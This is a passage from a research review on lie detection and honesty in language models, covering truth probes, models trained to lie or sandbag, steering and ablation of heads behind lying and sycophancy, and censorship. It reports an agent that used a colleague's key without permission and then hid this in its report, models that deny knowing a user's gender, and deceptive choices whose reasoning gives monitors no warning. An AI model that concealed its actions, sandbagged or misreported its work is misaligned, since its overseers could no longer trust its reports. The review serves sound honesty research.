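Three further tests are designed to identify the property that the probes tracked instead of truth. In each test, the false answer scores higher than the true one on some other property, so a probe that tracks that property will rank the false answer first.

The likelihood test is a quiz in which wrong answers earn points. After many rounds of wrong answers, the model is almost certain to give another, so the correct answer becomes improbable. In the persona-belief test, the prompt describes someone called Nora who privately thinks that 7 × 6 is 13, and leaves the model free to agree or disagree with her. In the compliance test, the model must give the answer to 7 + 6 in square brackets. The correct answer, 13, breaks this rule because it appears in round brackets, while the wrong answer, 11, appears in square brackets.

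On Llama, all but one of the earlier probes scored below 0.4 on the compliance test, and several scored close to zero. They ranked the obedient wrong answer above the disobedient right one. The exception scored 0.956, but it ranks most other things backwards, so that score doesn't show that it is a good probe. A likely reason for the low scores is that researchers usually train such probes on honest and dishonest replies. Post-training teaches models to be honest, so a dishonest reply breaks a rule, and the probe can learn to detect the broken rule.

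Compliance doesn't explain everything, though. On Llama, the probe trained on replies that repeat or contradict the system prompt got the compliance test almost entirely backwards but still scored 0.901 under the shared character prompt. A probe trained the same way on Gemma 3 scored 0.989 on the compliance test. On Gemma 4, the "Did you lie?" probe passed all three tests with scores of 0.99 or better but scored only 0.171 under the character prompt. Von Klinski and colleagues infer from the Gemma 4 result that other confounders remain to be found.

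Their own probe is trained on simple statements about cities, Spanish words and chemical symbols, with negated versions of each. They add questions that come with an instruction to answer wrongly. For example, the system prompt might say to answer "No" to every question, and the question might be whether oxygen has the symbol O. The researchers supply both answers and label them by truth alone, so "Yes" counts as honest even though it disobeys. A classifier trained on such pairs can't use obedience as a shortcut. Leaving out the chemical symbols barely changed the results, but the otherwise similar probe trained without the wrong-answer instructions scored only 0.885 under the shared character prompt.

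The perfect scores on the confounder tests are unsurprising, as the researchers note, because they designed the training data to remove those shortcuts. The 0.976 is more informative because the training data contains no flat-earthers or phrenologists. It supports the conclusion Sturgeon and colleagues reached with user-supplied statements, that while Llama speaks as someone with false beliefs, its activations still separate what the ordinary assistant would call true from what it would call false.

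That separation weakens for some characters. On Gemma 3, the new probe averaged 0.900 under the shared prompt, but only 0.693 for the Harry Potter wizard. The hardest character for each of the three models was fictional. Von Klinski and colleagues suggest that pretraining text describes these fictional worlds so fully that facts about them have become entangled with facts about the real world.

### Models that learned to lie in training

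Lies that come from training are harder to study because there is no prompt to remove. Cooney and colleagues studied them in 13 model organisms, which are models deliberately trained to have a known fault. They built seven kinds from two 27-billion-parameter Qwen models. One kind learned that its user is a woman and that it must not admit knowing this. When asked to translate "Yesterday I went to the bakery" into French, it used the feminine form *allée*. When asked directly about the user's gender, it reasoned in its chain of thought (the text it writes before replying) that it knew the gender and should deny knowing it, and then did so.

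They compared three detectors that read activations or output probabilities, first on lies that a prompt had asked for and then on the trained models. Balanced accuracy is the average of the share of lies a detector catches and the share of honest replies it lets through, so guessing gives 0.5. The figures are medians:

| Detector | Balanced accuracy, prompted lies | Balanced accuracy, trained lies | AUROC, prompted then trained |
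|---|---|---|---|
| Probe trained on honest and dishonest instructions | 0.85 | 0.52 | 0.91, then 0.75 |
| Probe on the answer to "Did you lie?" | 0.81 | 0.65 | 0.87, then 0.75 |
| Classifier on answers to 50 unrelated questions | 0.85 | 0.50 | 0.93, then 0.62 |

On trained lies, the instruction-trained probe's balanced accuracy is near chance, at 0.52, but its AUROC is 0.75, so it still ranks a lie above an honest reply three times out of four. Cooney and colleagues set each detector's threshold to flag 1% of ordinary replies, and that threshold was evidently wrong for the trained models. Part of the drop in accuracy is therefore a calibration failure. That matters to anyone who has to set a threshold in advance, but the probe's scores still partly separate lies from honest replies.

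Fine-tuning explains only some of the remaining failures. When the researchers prompted an ordinary Qwen to keep the secret about the user's gender, the instruction-trained probe and the unrelated questions also did badly, so they seem to handle this kind of lie poorly whether it comes from fine-tuning or a prompt. But the "Did you lie?" probe kept a balanced accuracy of 0.85 on the prompted version, which suggests that fine-tuning weakened it.

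A fourth detector did much better on the trained models. Another language model, GPT-5.5 Pro, read each conversation along with the chain of thought and reached a balanced accuracy of 0.82. Cooney and colleagues point out that this detector had an advantage. To be sure that a reply was a lie, they kept only replies whose chain of thought showed the hidden belief, so the lies in the test set were ones that a reader of the chain of thought could see.

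Testing a lie detector requires establishing what the model believes, which is itself a form of lie detection. A test can therefore include only lies that some existing method can expose, and detectors that resemble that method will look better than they are. The test leaves out lies that no current method can expose, which are the kind a highly capable model hiding a goal might tell.

Dropping the requirement doesn't help, because a detector is not wrong to leave a falsehood unflagged if the model repeated it by reflex. Cooney and colleagues surveyed seven families of model organisms and found little evidence that most of them held the beliefs they were supposed to be lying about. One family was built to sandbag, or deliberately underperform, but its creators wrote that their models "probably don't conceptualise themselves as sandbagging". Without better evidence of what the models believe,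 earlier reports are hard to interpret, whether they found that probes fail or succeed on trained liars.

Cooney and colleagues reduce this circularity with evidence from tasks that require the belief without asking about it, such as the French sentence. On held-out tasks, the Qwen 3.6 models trained on the gender secret acted on the intended gender in 78% of cases, and the Qwen 3.5 models did so in 60%. The models trained to do badly at mathematics in English reasoned about doing so on 94% of new problems, some of them disguised as interview puzzles. These results make a mere reflex unlikely, but they show the models using a belief in the translation, whereas the lie occurs in a different reply. Models that their developers have trained to censor certain subjects provide another test, because no researcher planted their falsehoods.

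### What would make a reading a belief?

Much of this difficulty comes from using the word "belief" for any distinction a probe detects. Herrmann and Levinstein propose four conditions for belief: accuracy, coherence, uniformity and use. These come in degrees, so the useful question is how far a given reading meets each one.

Accuracy alone is weak evidence that a probe tracks truth, because researchers can check a probe only on settled questions, where truth coincides with other properties. Herrmann and Levinstein's examples are being true and easy to verify online, and being true and believed by most Westerners. A probe that detected either property would also score well. The new probe from von Klinski and colleagues is ambiguous in the same way, because they discarded every question that the ordinary assistant got wrong. On the remaining questions, the model's default belief always matches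 the truth. The discarded questions would have made a better test, since a probe that reads the model's belief should match the model's mistakes.

The new probe's coherence training covers negation but not combinations such as "Paris is in France and Proust was a French author". A probe could also pass a coherence test by tracking what most Westerners believe, since those beliefs are roughly coherent too. But the test works even when nobody knows the answers. For example, the number of stars in the Milky Way is either even or odd, and a coherent probe can't rate both as more likely than not.

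A direction would fail the uniformity condition if its sign flipped from one subject to another. The results on uniformity are mixed. A probe trained on cities, translations and chemical symbols carried over to phrenology and miasma theory but did less well in invented worlds. Uniformity also depends on the tools available. Herrmann and Levinstein allow that truth may be represented at different layers for simple and compound sentences, and that a method able to predict which layer to read could still count as uniform.

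There is least evidence for the use condition, that the model relies on what the probe reads when it answers. To test this, an experimenter could push the activation for "umbrellas help keep people dry" towards false, then ask the model what to take out in the rain and see whether it now prefers a newspaper. But we can't say what the output should be without knowing what the model is trying to do, because a liar needs true beliefs as much as an honest speaker does. Von Klinski and colleagues tested whether their probe separates replies, but didn't alter what it reads to see whether the replies change. When Jayabahu added a truth direction to a Gemma model that had learned to lie, almost none of its answers became truthful.

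Herrmann and Levinstein leave open whether a belief must also be stable over time. They think it may be reasonable to expect some stability within a single conversation, but are more doubtful about requiring it while training is changing a model's weights.

### One conversation, several signals

Lampinen, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Linear representations in language models can change dramatically over a conversation*, found that a truth probe's readings can be very unstable within a conversation. They gave Gemma 3 27B a scripted conversation as though it had written its own side, then added a yes-or-no question with each possible answer in turn, and read the activations at the answer. The margin was positive if the true answer scored higher than the false one on a factuality direction.

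Their first direction reversed when the prompt included an "opposite day" instruction and a few examples. It had probably tracked which answer the situation called for. They then trained a new direction on both ordinary and opposite-day questions, and it no longer reversed under that prompt. But it could still reverse in longer conversations. After a scripted exchange in which the model described the spiritual power of chakras and claimed to be a god, the margin for questions about chakras turned negative, and the model's accuracy on them fell from 77.8% to 0%. The margin for general scientific facts remained positive, and accuracy on them was still 95%.

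When two copies of a model argued about whether they were conscious, the probe readings swung back and forth with the side the model was arguing. The readings hardly moved after a story about a civilisation inside the Sun, which the user had explicitly requested as science fiction. We would not expect a belief to switch every time the speaker changed sides. Lampinen and colleagues interpret these results as a sign that the representations follow the role the model is playing, and they doubt that its underlying knowledge has changed.

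This seems to conflict with the result from von Klinski and colleagues, who found that the truth reading mostly stays in place when the model plays a character with false beliefs. Both groups tested Gemma 3 27B and included orders to answer wrongly in a probe's training data. The length and content of the conversation may account for the difference. A one-line prompt naming a flat-earther contains no claims by the model, whereas by the end of the chakra conversation the model's own earlier turns are full of them. Von Klinski and colleagues tested only single exchanges and leave longer ones for later work. Lampinen and colleagues also chose questions whose answers they expected the conversation to change, which makes reversals more likely to turn up.

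A probe is one of several ways to measure a model's confidence. *Not One Belief* (Tran, 2026) measured confidence in four ways on the same conversations. Each conversation began with a short factual question. After the model answered, the user asked again, agreed, or said the answer was wrong and supplied another. The four measures were the confidence the model stated, the probability it gave to its own answer text, the probability it assigned to "true" when asked whether its answer was true, and the reading of a probe trained on first answers to predict whether they were correct and then frozen.

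On Qwen2.5-7B, the four measures moved in different directions. Stated confidence fell as the user kept talking, even when accuracy stayed level, while the probability of the answer text often rose on the same turns. The model's score for whether its answer was true barely changed, except when the user pushed a wrong answer. In those cases it dropped by 0.26 on average, and by 0.85 when the model gave up a correct answer for the wrong one.

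The probe's score rose when the model switched to the correct answer, as a truth probe's should, but it also rose when the model repeated a mistake. It rose on 79 of the 80 distinct questions that the model got wrong both times. Tran concludes that on this model the probe tracks the answer the model sticks to, and calls it a persistence readout. The probe reads the last layer, which may help explain this, because in the lying experiments on Llama 2 the late layers encoded the answer the model was about to give more reliably than the truth. The finding partly held on Llama-3-8B but not on held-out questions in four other models. Tran altered no activations, so the evidence is correlational.

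Villegas-Suarez and colleagues found a similar split after training Qwen3.6-27B on wrong answers to mathematics, trivia, cooking and sports questions. The model gave wrong answers when it wrote freely, but when it had to choose between written options, its probabilities still favoured the right ones. Their truth probe became worse at separating the trained kind of error from the truth as the errors became more extreme. An experimenter could therefore conclude from the multiple-choice test that the belief had survived, or from the probe that it had weakened.

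Agolli (2026), in *Can an AI Agent Be Epistemically Akratic?*, considers an agent whose states disagree like this, one that keeps a conclusion while judging that it has no justification for it. Agolli distinguishes the information a system contains, which an outsider could recover from its internal states, from the information it uses to reach and keep its conclusions, and from the information available when it assesses itself. These can differ in current language models. Agolli argues that an agent may do well to keep a conclusion that its self-assessment rejects, if whatever maintains the conclusion is sensitive to errors that the assessment can't detect.

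Probe results establish the weakest of these. An AUROC of 0.976 shows that Llama contains the ordinary assistant's answer even when it speaks as a flat-earther. A stated confidence or a reply to "Did you lie?" shows what the model can access when it reports on itself. Training can change that access separately, as it did in the model that denied knowing its user's gender.

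## Can the step from belief to statement be changed on its own?

When Reblitz-Richardson removed one direction from OLMo-3 and Qwen2.5, the models stopped refusing, and their answers about right and wrong hardly changed. An equivalent intervention for honesty would change whether a model states what it believes without changing the belief. Campbell and colleagues came close when they copied the output of 46 attention heads from honest runs into lying runs and got mostly correct answers, but the copied activations may have contained those answers. Only removing a component avoids this problem, because if a lying model then tells the truth, the truth must have come from the parts that remain.

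### Switching off a lie

Huan, Prabhudesai and colleagues (2025), in *Can LLMs Lie?*, tested this on Llama-3.1-8B with prompts such as "Tell a lie. What is the capital of Australia?" They chose questions that the model got wrong less than 10% of the time when asked plainly and more than 90% of the time when told to lie. They then searched for the attention heads whose removal reduced lying the most. With the top 12 of its 1,024 heads switched off, the model gave wrong answers about as rarely when told to lie as when asked plainly. When asked for an untruthful answer about who Jeff Bezos is, the intact model described a line cook from New Orleans, while the model with 20 heads switched off described the founder of Amazon.

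The model seems to form the lie at the template tokens between the user's question and the reply. Huan and colleagues decoded the intermediate layers at those tokens as if each were the final layer, and found candidate lies such as "Sydney" and "Melbourne". Switching off the MLPs at those tokens in roughly the first 15 layers made the model worse at lying, and it often gave the correct answer instead. Blocking attention at different depths showed that information about the subject of the question ("Australia") reaches the template tokens at about layer 10, and information about the words that ask for a lie reaches them at layers 11 to 12. The last token, which produces the first word of the answer, receives the result at about layer 13.

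The model did not use the template tokens in this way when it told the truth, so Huan and colleagues conclude that lying needs a computation that truth-telling does not. Refusal forms in much the same place. Zhao and colleagues found that models refuse far less often when the template tokens are missing. In both cases the model has everything it needs by the end of the user's message, and the lie or refusal develops afterwards.

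But the extra computation may not be specific to lying. An instruction to answer in rhyme, or to name the second-largest city instead of the capital, would also require the model to combine the question with another requirement. Yang and colleagues found that the truth direction turned during lying about as much as a left-right direction turned during a change of viewpoint, which is a reason to expect that the extra computation isn't specific to lying either. A natural control would be a harmless instruction that changes the answer as much as lying does.

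A more serious doubt is that some of the 12 heads may carry the word "lie" from the prompt to the template tokens. Without them, the model would lose the instruction and answer as it would any ordinary question, so its correct answer would show only that it knows the capital of Australia. An experimenter could check by asking the edited model what the prompt told it to do. If it reports that the prompt asked for a lie but still answers truthfully, the edit acted somewhere between understanding the instruction and carrying it out.

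### Taking the falsehood away

Models also repeat falsehoods without being told to. Davide and Collovà (2026), in *Knowing, and Saying It Only When Asked*, tested Minerva-7B, a model trained on equal amounts of Italian and English text. For each of 25 facts, they put one falsehood into five kinds of prompt. The model went along with the falsehood for three or four of the 25 facts when the prompt asserted it, cited an invented source for it or said everyone agreed with it, and for one when the prompt used a leading question. It went along with the falsehood for 18 facts when the prompt took it for granted while asking about something else, as in "how many inhabitants does London, capital of France, have?"

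The model made 29 errors across all the prompts. Davide and Collovà examined them with a Jacobian lens, a tool that translates intermediate activations into scores for words the model could say. In 25 of the 29 cases, the correct answer ranked among the top ten words somewhere in layers 19 to 29. For those 25 cases they removed the direction that the lens assigns to the false answer, at every token in those layers, and had the model write its reply again. They repeated the procedure with other directions as controls:

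| Direction removed | Replies corrected | Replies changed in any way |
|---|---|---|
| The false answer | 11 of 25 | 22 of 25 |
| A random direction of the same size | 0 | 7 |
| An unrelated word | 0 | 3 |
| The true answer | 0 | 12 |
| A truth probe | 0 | 3 |

Two people labelled the replies in the first two rows without knowing which direction had been removed. Before discussing their labels, they agreed on whether the model had corrected itself in 84% of the false-answer replies. The model corrected itself in 11 of the 25 cases (44%, with a 95% interval from 27% to 63%). Five other replies improved partly, six did not change in substance and three got worse. The sample is small, and 18 of the 25 cases come from one kind of prompt.

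The controls make it unlikely that the truth returned because of general disturbance. Removing the true answer's direction disturbed about half the replies and corrected none. But the controls don't show that the model had believed the truth and held it back. The intervention makes one name hard for the model to produce, and the model then gives its next best candidate. Davide and Collovà confirmed the effect by removing the true answer's direction from 116 prompts that the model had answered correctly. The true name disappeared from 99 replies, and one reply attributed the Mona Lisa to "an Italian artist named Italian painter".

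The correct name can also appear in the top ten without the model believing it is the right answer. At an early layer, the lens returned several other painters for a question about the Mona Lisa, as one would expect from a model gathering plausible names.

The result for the truth probe resembles Jayabahu's, in which adding a truth direction elicited almost no truthful answers. Davide and Collovà trained their probe to separate prompts with true premises from prompts with false ones, and it was 77% accurate on facts it had not seen. They conclude that a readable signal need not control what the model says. But the probe reached that accuracy at layer 10, and they removed its direction from layers 19 to 29, where its accuracy had fallen to about 61%. They chose those layers to match the other rows of the table, which is fair to the false-answer direction but puts the probe at a disadvantage,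 because its signal may affect the answer in earlier layers.

### Silencing the heads that object

In the work on Llama and Minerva, removing something restored truthful output. Pandey (2026), in *LLMs Know They're Wrong and Agree Anyway*, found the opposite in Gemma-2-2B. In the prompts, the user states a wrong answer to a trivia question and asks "Am I correct?" A model that says yes may be unable to detect the error, or it may detect the error and agree anyway. These problems need different fixes, because a model that already detects the error doesn't need better knowledge.

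Pandey looked for attention heads that respond differently to right and wrong claims. Each head's score is the size of the difference between its average output to the residual stream on wrong claims and its average output on right ones. Pandey ranked the heads once on claims that a user had made and once on bare statements the model had to call true or false, with different facts in each set. In Gemma-2-2B, which has 208 heads, the two top-15 lists shared 13 heads, where chance would give about one. Across twelve open models with 1.5 to 72 billion parameters, the lists shared between 40% and 87% of their heads.

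Silencing the 13 shared heads in Gemma-2-2B raised its agreement with users' wrong claims from 28% to 81%, while its accuracy on the true-or-false statements went from 69% to 70%. It shifted the margin between agreeing and disagreeing by 3.91, compared with 0.61 for silencing other heads that write equally large vectors. Pandey concludes that the heads control deference to the user rather than the model's knowledge.

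This result is the closest match to the refusal experiments, since a small edit removes a behaviour and barely changes a separate measure of judgment. It is a little surprising because Pandey selected the heads partly for their response to true and false statements. If the model needed those heads to assess the statements, accuracy should have dropped. The model must have another way of reaching its true-or-false answer.

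However, the accuracy test uses a different prompt. It shows that the edited model can still assess a bare statement, but not whether the model recognized a wrong answer as wrong while telling a user it was correct. Reading the model's assessment from its activations during the agreeing replies would test this. The evidence that heads register the error has a similar weakness in Gemma, because the averages cover all the prompts with wrong claims. The intact model rejected 72% of those claims, so much of the signal may come from replies in which it corrected the user.

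Qwen3-8B is more useful on this last point because it agreed with every wrong claim in the test set, so any difference in its activations between right and wrong claims must exist while it agrees. A probe trained on users' claims to this model had an AUROC of 0.85 when Pandey tested it on bare true and false statements, so the activations carry something about correctness that the replies lack. But the model's accuracy on the true-or-false test can't show that the silencing left its knowledge intact, because it was 50% both before and after, which is what guessing or answering "true" every time would give.

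Silencing the shared heads had the reverse effect on Qwen3-8B, where agreement with wrong claims fell by 61 percentage points. In the other five models that Pandey compared on the margin between agreeing and disagreeing, silencing the heads shifted the margin towards agreement, though the shift in Mistral-7B was hardly larger than the one from silencing heads of matched size. So selecting heads by their response to wrong claims finds heads that support correction in some models and agreement in at least one.

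In the two 70-billion-parameter Llama models, replacing the output of the shared heads with its average changed agreement by only 3 to 3.5 points, which in Llama-3.1 was no more than replacing random heads did. Pandey's explanation is that large models spread the work over many heads, so that others take over. Removing the direction that separates wrong claims from right ones raised agreement more, by 10.5 points in Llama-3.1-70B and 27 in Llama-3.3-70B.

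That direction comes from contrasting wrong claims with right ones, not replies that agree with replies that disagree, so it is closer to the harmfulness direction in the refusal experiments than to the refusal direction. Removing it may stop the model from detecting that the user is wrong, in which case the model agrees because its assessment has changed. Pandey reports the preserved accuracy for the silenced heads, so that result doesn't rule out this explanation for the direction.

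### Training that changes the answer

Llama-3.1-70B and Llama-3.3-70B share the same pretrained weights and differ only in post-training. Agreement with wrong claims fell from 39% in the older model to 3.5% in the newer one, while the overlap between the two lists of heads changed little, from 57 of the top 72 to 51. Pandey infers that the new training reduced the model's tendency to agree but left the mechanism that detects the error in place.

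Removing the direction from each model gives a rough idea of how much of the improvement depends on it. Agreement rises to about 49.5% in the older model and 30.5% in the newer one, narrowing the gap between them from 35.5 points to 19. The newer model therefore loses nearly half of its advantage, and the remainder suggests that Meta's training also made it less inclined to agree in some other way. The persistence of the heads is weaker evidence than it looks, because a head that still responds strongly to wrong claims can stay near the top of both lists even if later layers use its output quite differently.

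Pandey also trained Mistral-7B and Gemma-2-2B to prefer replies that correct the user when the user is wrong and agree when the user is right. A comparison model went through the same training with the preferences shuffled. Agreement with wrong claims fell from 28% to 2% in Mistral and from 52% to 28% in Gemma. Gemma's starting rate was only 28% in the silencing experiment, so the rate depends heavily on the questions. The AUROC of a probe trained on users' claims and tested on bare statements changed little, from 0.844 to 0.836 in Mistral and from 0.674 to 0.648 in Gemma.

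Zhao and colleagues found something similar when they trained models to accept harmful requests and the internal harm reading survived. Pandey's training made the models behave better and Zhao's made them behave worse, but in both cases a modest amount of training changed the reply more than the internal reading. We should expect this for facts, since training a model to tell users that Sydney is not the capital of Australia shouldn't make it forget that Canberra is.

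The two sets of heads also overlapped before any post-training. In the untuned version of Qwen2.5-1.5B, 7 of the top 15 heads appeared on both lists, about ten times the number expected by chance. Refusal likewise had a weak precursor in the pretrained OLMo-3.

### Reporting one thing and reasoning with another

A model that lies well should still use the truth for everything except the lie. The clearest laboratory model of this is still the colour task in which Steele and colleagues changed the colour that Qwen2.5-3B reported without changing which person it chose on the basis of that colour. The subspaces that controlled the two answers were nearly perpendicular (average cosine 0.11). In Falcon3-3B, the average cosine was 0.17. Changing the reported colour in that model often changed the choice of person too, and intervening on the choice of person changed the reported colour in 29% of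 cases.

The depth of the intervention may explain some of the difference. Steele and colleagues intervened at layer 34 of 36 in Qwen and at layer 13 of 22 in Falcon3. By layer 34 the model has probably finished applying the rule, so changing the colour there comes too late to affect the choice of person. At layer 13 the model may not have applied the rule yet. If so, the clean result in Qwen arises because the model works out the conclusion before it writes the report, and an earlier intervention in Qwen might give a result more like Falcon3's. The reporting step would still be separable, but a separation in time is a weaker finding than two independent copies of the value.

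### Agents that hide what they did

Agents, models that carry out tasks by issuing commands, sometimes have to report on their own actions, and anyone can see in the conversation what they knew about those actions. Fayyazi, Kamal and Pedram (2026), in *The Agent Knew*, gave four open models simulated office tasks in which one fact, such as a note that a key belongs to a colleague, decides whether an action is allowed. In one episode, Muse-Glimmer-30B (Muse) deployed a software fix with a colleague's personal key. It then asked permission as though it had not yet acted, and the colleague refused. Muse wrote in its private reasoning that "The deployment already happened with unauthorized key," but told the user that the request could not be completed.

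Muse misreported 71% of the forbidden actions it took after seeing the deciding fact. This is a clearer case of belief without truthful report than most, because the model states the fact in its reasoning but conceals it in its report. In episodes from several models where the agent had asked permission after acting, adding an accurate log of the agents' actions just before the report lowered the rate of false reports only from 80% to 71%, so the false reports were evidently not lapses of memory.

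Fayyazi and colleagues tried to make Muse's reports honest by steering, and the direction that made a difference was separate from their lie detector, which is a linear readout of the activations just before the report. To find the honesty direction, they had the model write many reports from the same moment in each episode, just before the report, and kept the 87 episodes that produced both honest and lying reports. For each episode they subtracted the average activation of the lying reports from that of the honest ones, then averaged the differences across episodes. Both kinds of report start from the same moment in the same task, so the subtraction removes the subject matter.

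| Direction used for steering Muse | Share of reports that were false, before | After |
|---|---|---|
| A probe for the fact that decides whether the action is allowed | 0.22 | 0.23 |
| The lie detector | 0.79 | 0.81 |
| The lie detector, at the strongest setting | 0.73 | 0.84 |
| A random direction | 0.71 | 0.69 |
| The honesty direction | 0.71 | 0.44 |

The rows come from different sets of episodes, so only the change within each row means much. On the same episodes, the share of false reports was 0.67 under the random direction and 0.45 under the honesty direction. A repeat on 196 new episodes gave a similar gap, 0.75 versus 0.49.

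The honesty direction and the lie detector are almost exactly perpendicular (cosine −0.009), but this is weak evidence that detecting a lie and producing one involve different representations. Fayyazi and colleagues also compared the detector with a second copy trained on the other half of the data, and those two were nearly perpendicular as well (−0.02). Many different weightings of the activations can predict the same label about equally well, so the weights of any one detector reveal little about where a model represents lying. The steering results in the table are better evidence than the angle, but it is hard to generalize from them to other detectors because this one was weak on Muse in particular, with an AUROC of about 0.6 on new episodes.

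The honesty steering worked through the model's private reasoning. Steering only the reasoning lowered false reports from 0.79 to 0.56, about as much as steering both the reasoning and the report. When Fayyazi and colleagues steered only the report, the text degenerated into repetition. Muse therefore seems to choose to conceal while it reasons about what to write, which may take hundreds of tokens. If it has a reporting stage, that stage is not a final filter applied to a finished plan. Refusal in GPT-OSS-20B, which also reasons before it answers, was similarly hard to change with a single direction and easier to change by inserting text into the reasoning.

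Several results limit what the steering shows. It had little effect until the researchers added the direction at eight times its natural size, which made the text worse. In the episode with the colleague's key, the steered report admitted the deployment, but in garbled prose. Steered outputs were longer, and Muse produced a report in only 80% of the episodes, against 96% under the random direction. A refined version of the experiment, with stricter limits on text quality, failed the test that the researchers had set in advance. The direction also did not help when they let episodes continue after a forbidden action. Few agents in those episodes asked for permission afterwards, the lies took other forms, and the share of false reports rose from 0.48 to 0.60. The direction seems to act on one kind of lie in one model.

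### Is honesty or lying the added step?

Removing the refusal direction leaves a model that complies. We can read this as a statement about defaults, in which the model would ordinarily answer and refusal is something extra that stops it. The two-step account of honesty in its simplest form borrows this picture. It supposes that a model forms a belief and that a reporting stage then makes the statement truthful, so that removing the stage would leave a model that says whatever suits the prompt. The interventions only partly bear this out:

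| Removed | Model | Before | After |
|---|---|---|---|
| Refusal direction | Qwen2.5-7B | Refused every harmful request | Refused none |
| 12 heads used in lying | Llama-3.1-8B | Lied when told to | Answered correctly about as often as when asked plainly |
| Direction of the false answer | Minerva-7B | Repeated a falsehood in 25 cases | Corrected 11 |
| 13 heads that respond to wrong claims | Gemma-2-2B | Agreed with 28% of wrong claims | Agreed with 81% |
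| 25 heads that respond to wrong claims | Qwen3-8B | Agreed with every wrong claim | Agreed with 61 points fewer |

In Llama-3.1-8B and Minerva, removing something from the model made it more truthful, so lying is the extra step there and the counterpart of refusal. Gemma fits the simple account better. Without the 13 heads it agrees with the user more, so correcting the user is the extra step. Qwen3-8B changed in the opposite direction from Gemma, but it had agreed with everything and scored at chance on true-or-false questions, so it may only have lost a habit of saying yes. To know whether it became more truthful, we would also need its answers to correct claims.

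The conflict between Llama and Gemma mostly goes away if we consider which reply is easiest for the model to give. When asked plainly for the capital of Australia, the easy reply is "Canberra", and a model has to do extra work to say "Sydney". When a user proposes Sydney and asks for confirmation, the easy reply is yes, and objecting takes extra work. In both cases, the component that researchers can remove is the one that moves the model away from the easy reply. Refusal fits this pattern too, because the easy reply to a request is to answer it.

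On this view, neither honesty nor lying is always the added step. Correcting a user is most like refusal, since in both cases the model detects something wrong with what the user said and doesn't go along with it. An instructed lie resembles refusal in another way, because an additional computation at the template tokens replaces the plain answer. But removing an instructed lie and removing refusal have opposite effects on obedience, which matters for safety. An edit that restores the truth makes the model less obedient, because the prompt told it to lie, while an edit that removes refusal makes it more obedient.

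*Think Before You Lie* (2026) offers separate evidence that deception is the less natural state. Yuan, Ghandeharioun and colleagues gave open models from Google, Alibaba and the Allen Institute dilemmas with an honest and a deceptive option. In one, a manager praises the user for a teammate's analysis, and admitting this would cost the user a raise, which ranges from $1,000 to $100,000. Asked to choose immediately, the models favoured the honest option about 80% of the time. They favoured it more often after writing out their reasoning, and in general more often still when the reasoning was longer.

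The researchers then disturbed the choices by rewording the dilemma, having the model reason again from the same prompt, or adding a small amount of random noise to its activations. Each time, deceptive choices switched to honest ones much more often than the reverse. Yuan and colleagues interpret this to mean that deceptive answers occupy small, unstable regions of the model's internal space, while honest ones occupy large, stable regions, so almost any movement carries the model towards honesty.

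The 80% preference for honesty partly explains the asymmetry in switching. If a model ignored the details of each dilemma and picked the honest option at random 80% of the time, then on choosing again it would switch 80% of its deceptive choices but only 20% of its honest ones, without any effect of geometry. Among 100 dilemmas, 16 would switch in each direction. The real models don't choose at random like this, but any strong preference for honesty would produce high switching rates among deceptive answers.

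Another measurement is harder to explain in this way. Yuan and colleagues stopped the model after each sentence of its reasoning and asked for its choice. They kept equal numbers of runs that moved from honesty to deception and from deception to honesty. Honest stretches lasted longer than deceptive ones, even in runs that ended in deception. The general lean towards honesty could still lengthen the honest stretches within each run, so the test helps distinguish the two explanations but does not settle which is right.

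The reasoning did not explain the deceptive choices. Another model, Gemini 3 Flash, read the reasoning with the final decision cut off and tried to predict the choice. It correctly predicted about 97% of the honest choices but only about 53% of the deceptive ones, which is no better than guessing. Someone reading such reasoning would have little warning of deception. In the agent study, by contrast, the agents often admitted in their reasoning what they then hid in their reports.

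Yuan and colleagues found that more room to think made models more honest, and they point out that people tend to become less honest when they have time to deliberate. Their result seems to conflict with the idea that lying needs extra computation, since more room to think should then help a model lie. But the tasks were different. Llama had to invent a wrong answer to a question it could answer correctly, which takes work whatever the model's inclination. The models facing a dilemma only had to choose between the letters A and B, which were equally easy to write. The deceptive option was often to stay silent, and the models recommended it without asserting anything they believed to be false. The study is therefore evidence about whether models favor honesty when it has a downside, and much less about how they turn a belief into a false statement.

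One experiment could test whether the removable step is whatever departs from the easy reply. It would give a single model the same facts in three prompts: a plain question, an order to lie, and a user's wrong claim. Switching off the heads behind the lie should make the model answer truthfully when ordered to lie. If the same heads also help it contradict a user, switching them off might make it agree more with wrong claims. Pandey's rankings give some reason to expect this. In seven models, the heads that mattered most when a user made a wrong claim overlapped with those that mattered most under an instruction to lie. The overlap ranged from 25% in Phi-4 to 74% in Qwen3-8B.

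All of this assumes that the answer a model gives most readily to a plain question is true. If developers have trained a model to censor a subject, that answer may be false, and nothing in the prompt marks where it departs from what the model encodes as true.

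## What happens when one model both refuses and states falsehoods about the same subject?

Chinese companies such as Alibaba and DeepSeek train their models to censor subjects the Chinese government treats as sensitive, such as the killing of protesters around Tiananmen Square in 1989. Many of these models are open-weight, meaning their trained parameters are public, so researchers can read and edit their activations. When asked about a censored subject, one of these models may refuse, deflect, state a falsehood or answer correctly, and it may do several of these when asked the same question repeatedly.

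Censorship therefore makes it possible to test refusal and falsehood on the same material. The other experiments studied refusal mostly on harmful requests and falsehood mostly on simple facts. If one late step produces both, an edit that stops the refusals should also make the model more truthful. If separate steps produce them, the edited model should answer more often but no more truthfully.

### The same questions, different answers

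The widest comparison comes from Frank (2026), in *Detection Is Cheap, Routing Is Learned*, which covers nine open-weight models from five developers: Alibaba, DeepSeek, Zhipu, OpenBMB and, for contrast, Microsoft. Human reviewers classified 128 answers that four of the models gave to sensitive questions in Chinese:

| Model | Accurate | Propaganda | Evasive | Refused |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B (Alibaba) | 3% | 94% | 12% | 0% |
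| DeepSeek-R1-7B (DeepSeek) | 0% | 78% | 41% | 0% |
| GLM-4-9B (Zhipu) | 88% | 0% | 3% | 12% |
| Phi-4-mini (Microsoft) | 34% | 9% | 59% | 0% |

An answer can fall into more than one category, so the rows can add up to more than 100%. The "evasive" column is the least reliable, because two reviewers agreed perfectly on which answers were refusals but only moderately on which were evasive.

Another Zhipu model, GLM-Z1-9B, gave detailed and accurate answers to all 32 sensitive questions in English, including provocative ones about Tiananmen. In Chinese it refused about 19% of the questions and slanted many of its other answers towards the official account. It evidently had the facts, at least when answering in English.

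Liu, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *What a Model Refuses, a State Fears*, studied what triggers political refusals in ten models. They changed only whether each request concerned China, a foreign country or an invented place. Models from Chinese developers refused the version about China much more often. Refusals depended more on whether a request would help people organize than on whether it criticized the government, and the models were more likely to refuse help with organizing even when the rally was peaceful and supported the government.

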